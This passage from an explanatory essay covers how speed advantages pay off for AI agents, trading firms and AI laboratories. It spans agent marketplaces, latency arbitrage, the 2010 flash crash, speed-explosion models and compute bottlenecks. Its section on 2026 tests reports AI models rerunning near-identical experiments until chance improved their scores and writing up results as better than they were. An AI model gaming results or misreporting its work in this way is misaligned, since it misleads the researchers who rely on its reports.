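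The seller's memory is therefore most valuable against buyers who don't think ahead. A buyer's own agent could think ahead for them, or hide the purchase history by using a new account. The seller could respond by checking identities or sharing records with other sellers. Buyers who can't wait are still vulnerable, because refusing the first price means going without the advice for a month.

A bad memory can be an advantage in bargaining. In the model in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), two sides must choose between two courses of action before a deadline, and one side doesn't know how much time has passed. That side may rationally reject a final offer because, as far as it knows, a better one could still come. The other side knows this and may concede near the deadline to keep the talks from failing. An agent with a perfect clock and memory wouldn't have this reason to reject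 the offer. But the model doesn't let the sides compensate each other with money, so it applies better to a dispute over which of two plans to adopt than to the sale of a house.

### The first proposal in Magentic Marketplace

All these models assume that bargainers compare their options carefully. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents do. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as flautas and outdoor seating, and gained nothing from an order that lacked any of them. The researchers told the customers' agents to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

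When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with more search results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many appeared in the results.

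Every model strongly preferred the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal in every run. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but their mildest result is lower. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

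These selection rates measure how much the order of arrival matters, but not how much better a later proposal would have to be to win. If three proposals are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first. The search results are better evidence that taking the first proposal leaves customers worse off. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more search results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early and accept them.

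In Rubinstein's model, the benefit of speed depends on how many times faster one side is than the other. In this market, a business that replies a millisecond before its competitors gets the same advantage as one that replies an hour before them. Businesses could therefore end up racing for tiny gains in speed, as high-frequency traders did in financial markets. The marketplace could prevent this by collecting proposals for a minute and showing them all together in random order. A customer could also tell their agent to get three proposals before paying.

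### Do newer models have the same bias?

Studies from 2026 have examined related habits but have not repeated the test of response speed. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, showing the options in both orders. Five small models, each with at most eight billion weights, chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded more to the hotels themselves, and more capable models generally chose more consistently.

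A model can be good at comparing two offers and still accept one before the other arrives. Kireyev's results don't show whether better models will stop favouring the first proposal, because the models saw all the hotels at once and never had to decide whether to wait for another offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were barely affected by the order of search results, yet they still strongly favoured the first business to send a proposal.

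*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shopping agents strongly favoured the options they saw first. It measures marketing's effect on these agents by the price premium that the marketing can offset. The same method could measure the value of a fast reply. If an agent still took the first proposal when a later one was 5% cheaper, but not when it was 10% cheaper, replying first would be worth between 5% and 10% of the price.

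AI agents also respond to the first price offered. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models in a simulated camera sale. Final prices were generally higher when the seller started at $550 than at $520, and on average they were lower still when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found an even stronger effect in markets where several agents post prices. The side that moved first tried to make a profit, but almost every agent on the other side opened at its reservation price, the worst price it was willing to accept.

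A faster agent could exploit this by always naming a price first. Its advantage would come from a weakness in the other agent, not from either side's patience, and developers might be able to train that weakness away. Moving first doesn't necessarily shorten negotiations. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory, and the number of rounds didn't differ significantly by whether the buyer or the seller opened. Some of the extra rounds came from agents that had agreed on a quantity but kept haggling over the price.

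### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated over Slack for a week without consulting them. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

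The company also ran three other versions of the market to collect data. Two of the four versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know which model they had.

Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

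Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher initial asking prices.

The experiment varied the agents' capability but not their speed. The Slack channel gave agents turns at random, so being faster wouldn't have helped an agent make its offer first. The results still matter to anyone buying speed, because smaller models usually run faster. In a market that rewards the first reply, a seller might do better with a model like Haiku, even at a lower price per sale. If the market gave everyone equal turns, the seller would still get lower prices but gain nothing from the extra speed.

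People may not notice when they have the worse agent. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company trading mostly cheap items, so they had little reason to check prices carefully. A business that loses sales because its agent replies too slowly might find this even harder to notice, since it may never learn that the customer bought from someone else.

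## What do markets that already run at machine speed show?

Financial markets have the longest record of businesses paying for faster software. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell shares or futures within fractions of a second, and most of these firms end the day holding almost none. The programs are far less capable than a modern AI model, but they compete directly on speed. Regulators can see who made each trade, so economists have been able to measure how much being faster is worth.

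### How a microsecond becomes a profit

A dealer posts two prices for a share and earns the difference by buying at the lower and selling at the higher. Suppose a dealer in London is offering to sell at £10.00 when index futures jump in Chicago, which makes the share worth £10.03. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, while five other traders send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order arrives first, the buyer gains 3p a share and the dealer loses 3p. If all six are equally fast, the dealer's cancellation arrives first only one time in six, so the dealer loses an average of 2.5p a share.

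When news makes a dealer's quoted prices out of date, fast traders can trade at those prices before the dealer changes them. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. The snipers don't know anything that the dealer doesn't. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchange. Because it processes orders one by one, somebody has to be first, even if everyone sees the news at the same moment and owns the same equipment. Dealers cover their expected losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay for the race.

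Sniping profits give every firm a reason to buy speed. If two equally fast firms split £100,000 a year in these profits and a faster data link costs £30,000 a year, a firm that bought the link alone would win every race and keep £70,000 instead of £50,000. Its rival would then have to buy the link too or earn nothing. With both links in place, each firm would keep £20,000, and together they would spend £60,000 a year of investors' money without either getting ahead.

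The real sums are much larger. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) cites a $300 million cable built in 2010. Firms have also bought microwave links and rented space beside the exchanges' computers.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, because they omit failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used fuller data, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained from the London Stock Exchange under its legal powers. These data covered all 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including replies to traders whose attempts came too late. The paper counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

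The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but by so little that random variation in the exchange's own computers reversed the order.

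About 22% of all trading in these shares took place in races. That share rose to 44% when messages up to three milliseconds apart counted as a race. The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner. About a fifth of races lost money when the trade was valued one second later, so winning a race didn't guarantee a profit.

Three firms won 55% of the races and six firms won 82%. The same six also accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were mostly racing each other. But they took money from slower participants as well as from each other. In races, the six did about 80% of the sniping but posted only 42% of the offers that snipers took, and slower participants posted the rest.

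Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 0.0053% of what they trade. Someone buying £10,000 of shares would pay about 53 pence, and a fund that trades £10 billion a year would pay about £530,000. The researchers put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain. Assuming that other stock markets resemble London's, they extrapolate to about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

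Sniping also shows up in American futures. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders usually accounted for 34% of the buying done by accepting existing offers. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and 15% in the first 100 after it. The pattern fits traders who take outdated offers and then stop, though the data don't establish whether they were reacting to public news or knew something that others didn't.

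### Being fast and being fastest

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a firm earns more when it gets faster but its rivals do too. The study followed 16 high-frequency firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks between 2010 and 2014. It measured each firm's reaction time by how soon the firm could place a new order after somebody accepted one of its existing offers.

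| Firm's rank by speed | Average trading revenue per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Outside the top five | 10,894 |
| In the top five, but not first | 26,345 |
| First | 50,984 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as the slower ones. Once the researchers had accounted for rank, a firm's reaction time had no statistically significant effect on its revenue. A firm's rank mattered much more than the size of its lead, unlike in the bargaining models of the previous section, where a side's share depends on how many times faster it replies.

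The fastest firms earned more because they got to more of the opportunities. Their revenue per krona traded was about the same as everyone else's.

Fast firms might do better because they are better run, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection. Firms that moved up the speed ranking afterwards improved their results more than firms that moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

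Over the five years, the top firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. Revenue in Sweden stayed as concentrated as before, although in an ordinary industry new competitors and better technology would be expected to spread the profits more widely. New firms were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

The arms race doesn't seem to have consumed all the winners' profits. Public filings from five large high-frequency firms show trading profits of 27% to 65% of revenue. Communications, equipment and other fixed costs made up only 15% to 30% of their total costs. These filings cover everything the firms did, so they don't show the profit from sniping alone.

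### What automated trading improved

Computers have also made trading cheaper. Until 2003, specialists on the New York Stock Exchange updated the best available prices by hand. The exchange then automated this for a few stocks at a time. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) compares stocks that had the new system with stocks that did not yet have it. Automation narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, particularly for large companies, and dealers lost less to better-informed traders. Because the exchange set the timetable, the comparison is good evidence that automation caused the improvement.

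High-frequency traders also help prices reflect news sooner. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) report in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* that these traders tend to buy and sell in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. But their trades predict prices only a few seconds ahead, so an investor who plans to hold a share for ten years gains very little from the earlier accuracy.

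The two sets of findings conflict less than the public argument about high-frequency trading suggests. Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as software replaced people on trading floors. The London races took place a decade later, between machines that were all far faster than any person. Replacing human specialists with computers made trading cheaper for nearly everyone, but a ten-microsecond lead over another computer mostly determines which firm gets the £2 at stake in a race.

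### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official investigation by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, traced the crash to a mutual fund company that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion (*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, 2010).

The company left the selling to a program. Every minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so the rule was meant to keep the sales from overwhelming the market. But volume also rose when traders were hurriedly passing contracts to each other, and the program then sold faster. It started at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

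High-frequency traders could not absorb sales on that scale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that while prices were falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The high-frequency firms together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and they sold roughly 2,000 of those shortly before the low point, as prices fell further. Their buying and selling followed prices in much the same way as on the three previous days, whereas slower dealers changed their behaviour. Even with the fast firms trading as usual, a market that relied on them had very little capacity to take the other side of a large sale.

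By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the futures exchange CME, told the US Senate that prices fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. Only 1,100 contracts changed hands in that time. CME's software then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 they were almost back where they had started.

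Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

The fund's program probably wasn't the only cause. In 2016 a US court ordered Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader living in Britain, to pay more than $38 million for price manipulation and spoofing (placing orders while intending to cancel them). According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the fund's program sold. One study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that about half of its orders stayed on the market until a buyer accepted them.

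### Halts, delays and auctions

A trading halt gives buyers time to appear. During CME's five-second pause, traders could place and cancel orders, but no trades could execute. Trading then resumed with an auction. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what has gone wrong, so programs probably placed many of the new orders.

The pause seems to have worked, since futures recovered and the shares that had no such pause did much worse, but this is a single case and the two markets differed in other ways. All E-mini trading is on one exchange, while an American share trades on many, so a halt on one of them could send sellers to the others. The SEC reported at the time that the stock exchanges had therefore proposed, within two weeks of the crash, a five-minute pause that would apply everywhere at once.

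Halts don't prevent sniping, which happens about once a minute on an ordinary day. A deliberate delay, often called a speed bump, can help if it applies to only some messages. In the London example, an exchange could hold every order to buy for one millisecond but process cancellations immediately. The dealer could then cancel in time even if the snipers were 900 microseconds faster. If the exchange delayed every message equally, the snipers would still win. But a dealer could also use an unequal delay to back out of trades with ordinary investors. Several exchanges, including ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange, proposed speed bumps in 2019, but regulators had not broadly agreed about them by the time of the London study.

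Budish and colleagues would replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived in each interval and execute them together at a single price. If the news broke in the middle of an interval, the dealer would have plenty of time to cancel. Being 10 microseconds faster would matter only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth, of the interval. If the dealer still failed to cancel, the five snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price from £10.00 towards £10.03 and leave the dealer with little or no loss.

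Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating sniping would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They calculated this from continuous trading rather than a trial, and they assume dealers would pass on their savings. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argue that auctions would attract more orders at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely, but they don't measure this.

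### Where AI agents would fit

The newest data in these studies are from 2015, so they describe fixed programs rather than AI agents. A language model would be too slow for sniping. At 71 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra's standard service takes 14 milliseconds to write a single token, and even a service that writes 750 tokens per second takes more than one millisecond. A typical London race lasts less than a hundredth of that time. Trading firms could still use language models to write and improve the fast programs that compete in these races.

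AI agents could race to trade on news that simple programs can't interpret, such as an ambiguous sentence in a central bank's statement. If two agents reach the same conclusion, the one that finishes a few milliseconds earlier gets the better price. Firms would then want the fastest AI service for the same reason they once wanted the fastest cables. A company that sells fast AI could collect much of the profit from these trades, as the sellers of data links do.

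Digital minds could make crashes either less or more likely. On May 6, 2010, an agent that understood its task might have noticed that prices had stopped making sense and stopped selling. But if hundreds of funds relied on copies of one model, the copies might all sell at once. In the 2010 crash, a single large seller was enough to exhaust the buyers.

### Which uses of speed resemble trading?

The comparison with trading works best where the prize is fixed and the first to arrive takes it. Digital minds might compete this way for an underpriced house, a scarce batch of chips or a customer whose agent tends to accept the first proposal it gets. Here a small lead can be worth as much as a large one, and spending on speed may not benefit the customer at all.

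The comparison with trading works badly for an engineer tracing a fault in a stopped factory. If a faster mind finds the fault an hour sooner, the factory makes an extra hour's worth of goods, even if another factory's engineer is faster. One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine everyone working twice as fast. The London snipers would share the same prize as before, but every stopped factory would restart sooner.

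In many activities, racing can both waste money and benefit the public. When two companies race to develop a drug, the patent goes to whichever finishes first, and the loser's spending may be largely wasted. But patients get the drug sooner than if both companies had worked slowly. Getting an effective drug a month earlier is worth far more to them than ten microseconds are to an investor, so the trading evidence alone is a poor reason to slow such a race.

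## Could speed give one company or state a lasting lead?

A trading firm that wins a race to trade first in London earns about £2 and enters the next race no faster than before. But a company that uses digital minds to improve digital minds could start its next round of research with faster minds. If every win made the next one more likely, rivals might never close a small early lead.

### The speed explosion

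Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the extreme version of this idea a "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it most briefly in 1996. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and digital minds take over that work at human speed. The first doubling takes two years. The minds then run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

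2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The series fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reached a similar result by adding machine researchers instead of speeding them up. He used two equations:

yearly growth of c = R × x

yearly growth rate of x = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machines. Solomonoff chose A so that the cost of computing would halve every four years if the community stayed the same size. As the community grows, the cost falls faster, and the same budget adds more machine researchers each year. If a year's spending could buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices, c becomes infinite after 11 years. This takes 4.6 years with ten times the spending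 and 21.5 years with a tenth of it, so a hundredfold difference in budgets changes the wait by less than a factor of five.

Solomonoff warned that when scientific equations produce an infinity, they have usually stopped being valid. Chalmers adds that physics limits how fast any computer can run. Factories would slow the process long before computers reached that limit. Suppose thinking takes 18 months of the original two-year doubling, and building and testing the chips takes the other six. The first three doublings would then take just over four years, and no doubling could take less than six months. Computers would be about 1,000 times as fast after eight years.

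Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends. In the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers would shorten the time to double a chip's transistors from 18 months to perhaps 17. His guess is about engineers with faster computers, not engineers who think faster, so it is weaker evidence about digital minds.

Recent arguments mostly focus on software, which can improve without new factories. A company can install a better algorithm on chips it already owns, so AI systems that improved their own algorithms might keep speeding up without new hardware. Nobody would know how to edit early brain emulations, so they couldn't improve themselves this way, but they could still work as fast researchers on someone else's software.

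### Three companies with the same chips

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the effect of fast AI researchers by comparing three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Time to work | Technical staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
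| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 | Today's mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers running at 50x human speed for one calendar year. The comparison starts with a much slower company, SlowCorp, because intuitions are stronger there. SlowCorp has 800 ordinary researchers and one week, and most people would expect it to achieve very little. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp, which falls between the two, would match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of its own time or less. If the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp matters as much as the step down to SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp would improve algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times.

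They made the two steps unequal on purpose, because extra staff help less in a large company. They assume that output rises with the 0.7 power of staff numbers between 800 and 4,000, and with the 0.3 power between 4,000 and 200,000. A fivefold increase in staff therefore multiplies output by 3.1, and the next fiftyfold increase multiplies it by only 3.2. AutomatedCorp would still be about 160 times as productive if nothing else held it back, because it has 50 times the working time as well as 3.2 times the output from staff. A guess of 20x already assumes that most of the extra labour is wasted.

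The main objection is that extra research labor might add very little. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water would barely increase the harvest on the same land. Similarly, NormalCorp may already have about the right number of researchers for its chips, in which case losing staff would hurt it more than gaining staff would help.

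Greenblatt and Lifland reply that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, and that research adapted and was useful at both ends of that range. But compute grew much faster than research staff over those years, so this doesn't show how well research would adapt to much more labour with the same chips. Their second reply is stronger. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than we do, but had the same computers, could also argue that thinking at our speed would gain them little, and they would probably be wrong. Without evidence that human researchers happen to be just fast enough, we have no special reason to think that the gains stop at human speed.

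### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists would frame the disagreement as a question about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If the elasticity is below one, compute sets a ceiling on the pace of research however many fast minds join in. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out the ceiling for a simple model that gives labour and compute equal weight. Writing s for the elasticity, the formula is:

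highest possible speed-up = 2^(s ÷ (1 − s))

One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which gives a ceiling between five and six times today's pace. Estimates from across the economy give ceilings from about 2 to 100 times that pace. Greenblatt and Lifland's 20x would be impossible under the lowest of these ceilings and easy under the highest.

Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers faster or cleverer. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model, an option a washing-machine factory doesn't have, and they can stop a failing experiment early and design a better one. For these reasons Forethought finds a ceiling below 10x implausible. It sees a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year,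 software alone would improve AI by as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute directly from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tested whether the companies bought more compute per researcher when researchers became more expensive relative to compute. The first version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute are good substitutes and that compute sets no ceiling on research progress.

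The second version counts experiments instead of computing power. As leading models grow, a nearly full-size experiment uses more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. Both results rest on 27 observations and on the assumption that research always used a third as much compute as training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies randomly vary the labour and compute they give research teams, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

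Even a high initial speed might not last, because ideas get harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much software efficiency improves when research effort doubles. If it more than doubles, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and if it less than doubles, progress tapers off. Their estimates for three fields of AI range from below doubling to above it. But about two thirds of the leading companies' research money goes on compute, and if compute stays fixed, they calculate that the return to adding only AI researchers falls to a third of what it was. All their estimates are then below doubling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that even the original estimates may be too high, since they come from years in which compute was growing quickly and probably caused some of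 the improvement.

Research also differs from manufacturing in a way that favours speed over copies. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams may write the same paper. One mind that thinks twice as fast wouldn't normally repeat its own work.

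### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same discovery, and each has a constant chance of finding it in any week. If one works s times as fast as the other, it wins with probability s ÷ (s + 1). A laboratory that is ten times as fast wins 10 times out of 11. If half of the work is waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, then by Amdahl's law the faster laboratory is only 1.8 times as fast overall, and it wins about 65% of the time.

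| Speed of the faster laboratory's minds | Chance of winning, no waiting | Chance of winning, half the work is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 67% | 57% |
| 10x | 91% | 65% |
| 50x | 98% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

A lasting lead requires more than one win. If the loser can copy each discovery and start the next race level, a laboratory with a 10x speed advantage over one rival wins five races in a row 62% of the time when there is no waiting, but 11% when half the work is waiting. Against ten independent laboratories at ordinary speed instead of one, it would win 50% of single races when there is no waiting and 15% when half the work is waiting.

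Luck matters less when the steps of a project are known in advance. Suppose a project takes the slower laboratory a year, and half of that time is spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up. A rival that works 10 times faster would finish in about six and a half months, so it would always win unless the slower laboratory had a head start of more than five months.

The effect of speed on a lead also depends on whether the slower laboratory can copy the faster one. If it can't, the gap grows. After a year at 1.8 times its rival's pace, the faster laboratory would be ahead by nearly ten months of the rival's work. At Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of 20 times, it would be ahead by 19 years of that work.

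### Tests of AI researchers in 2026

These calculations assume that AI systems can do the research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

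GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest, but they still didn't match the original, so having the right idea was not enough. Owen and Bye also stress that models have been improving fast at this kind of work.

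In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

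Faster agents with the same judgment would probably have produced the same rejected papers sooner. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers found serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying another approach. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample, but a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

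Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts more weight on the engineering. His *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI has already automated a major part of AI development, since most of the people he meets at leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. Research speeds up by less than this roughly fourfold increase in labour. If engineering used to take half of the time, doing it instantly would only double the pace, and people would spend all their time on the choices that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made badly.

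Newer models may choose better. But in November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to answer a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

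OpenAI divided the agents into groups, gave them different versions of the problem and told them to try varied approaches. After about 100 of them solved a related problem in around 50 hours, the company moved agents from other problems to this one. It also shared the most useful findings from each group with the others.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Spread over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, that is only 41 tokens per second each, slower than GPT-6 Astra's standard service, so no single agent had to think unusually fast. Together they did about a century of one agent's work in less than four days, which is evidence for the power of throughput more than of serial speed. The run cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the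 problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes this problem's share about $6.5 million.

The result doesn't contradict the two studies of AI research, because agents can check a proof without waiting for a training run. The Navier–Stokes agents also used an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, while the studies used public models from earlier in the year.

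The run also shows how easily a lead can disappear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had solved a simpler version of the problem in which the fluid has no viscosity. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that rumours about their work spread before they had finished it and prompted OpenAI to start. Less than five days later, OpenAI had its proof. Buckmaster alleges that information about the pair's method had reached the company, according to Scientific American. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the unpublished work. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. If OpenAI's account is right, a vague rumour that a problem was solvable was enough to prompt the effort.

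### Keeping a lead and catching up

Rivals can rent some of a leader's fast minds, but the developer selling them can decide who gets access, as OpenAI does with Ultrafast, and can keep the fastest for its own research.

Rivals can also copy much of what a model has learned by distilling it, which means training their own model on its answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000 at $40 per million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the original cost to develop. The copy may be worse, and distillation doesn't give rivals the leader's training methods or chips. Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer never releases, such as the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Published papers and employees who change jobs spread training methods. A thief who stole the model's weights would get all its abilities at once, but would still need many chips to run thousands of fast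 copies.

Followers have stayed fairly close so far. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders when it came out in April. At today's pace, a follower that far behind has a slightly worse model. If the leader's progress sped up twentyfold, three months would contain five years of today's progress. A rival still three months behind would then have a much less capable model than the leader.

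Chips are probably the hardest advantage to copy. If experiments limit the pace of research, the laboratory with the most compute can run the most experiments, and a rival with equally fast minds can't overcome its shortage of chips by thinking more. A government could strengthen such a lead by pooling the chips of several companies or restricting exports. But the lead would be less secure if the elasticity of substitution between compute and thought were high, because a rival could then make up for having fewer chips with more thought.

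Reinvestment could make all these advantages last longer. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" if AI helps to build better AI. A company can also reinvest its profits in chips, but it would have to divide them between serving paying customers and doing research.

### Would a lead be decisive?

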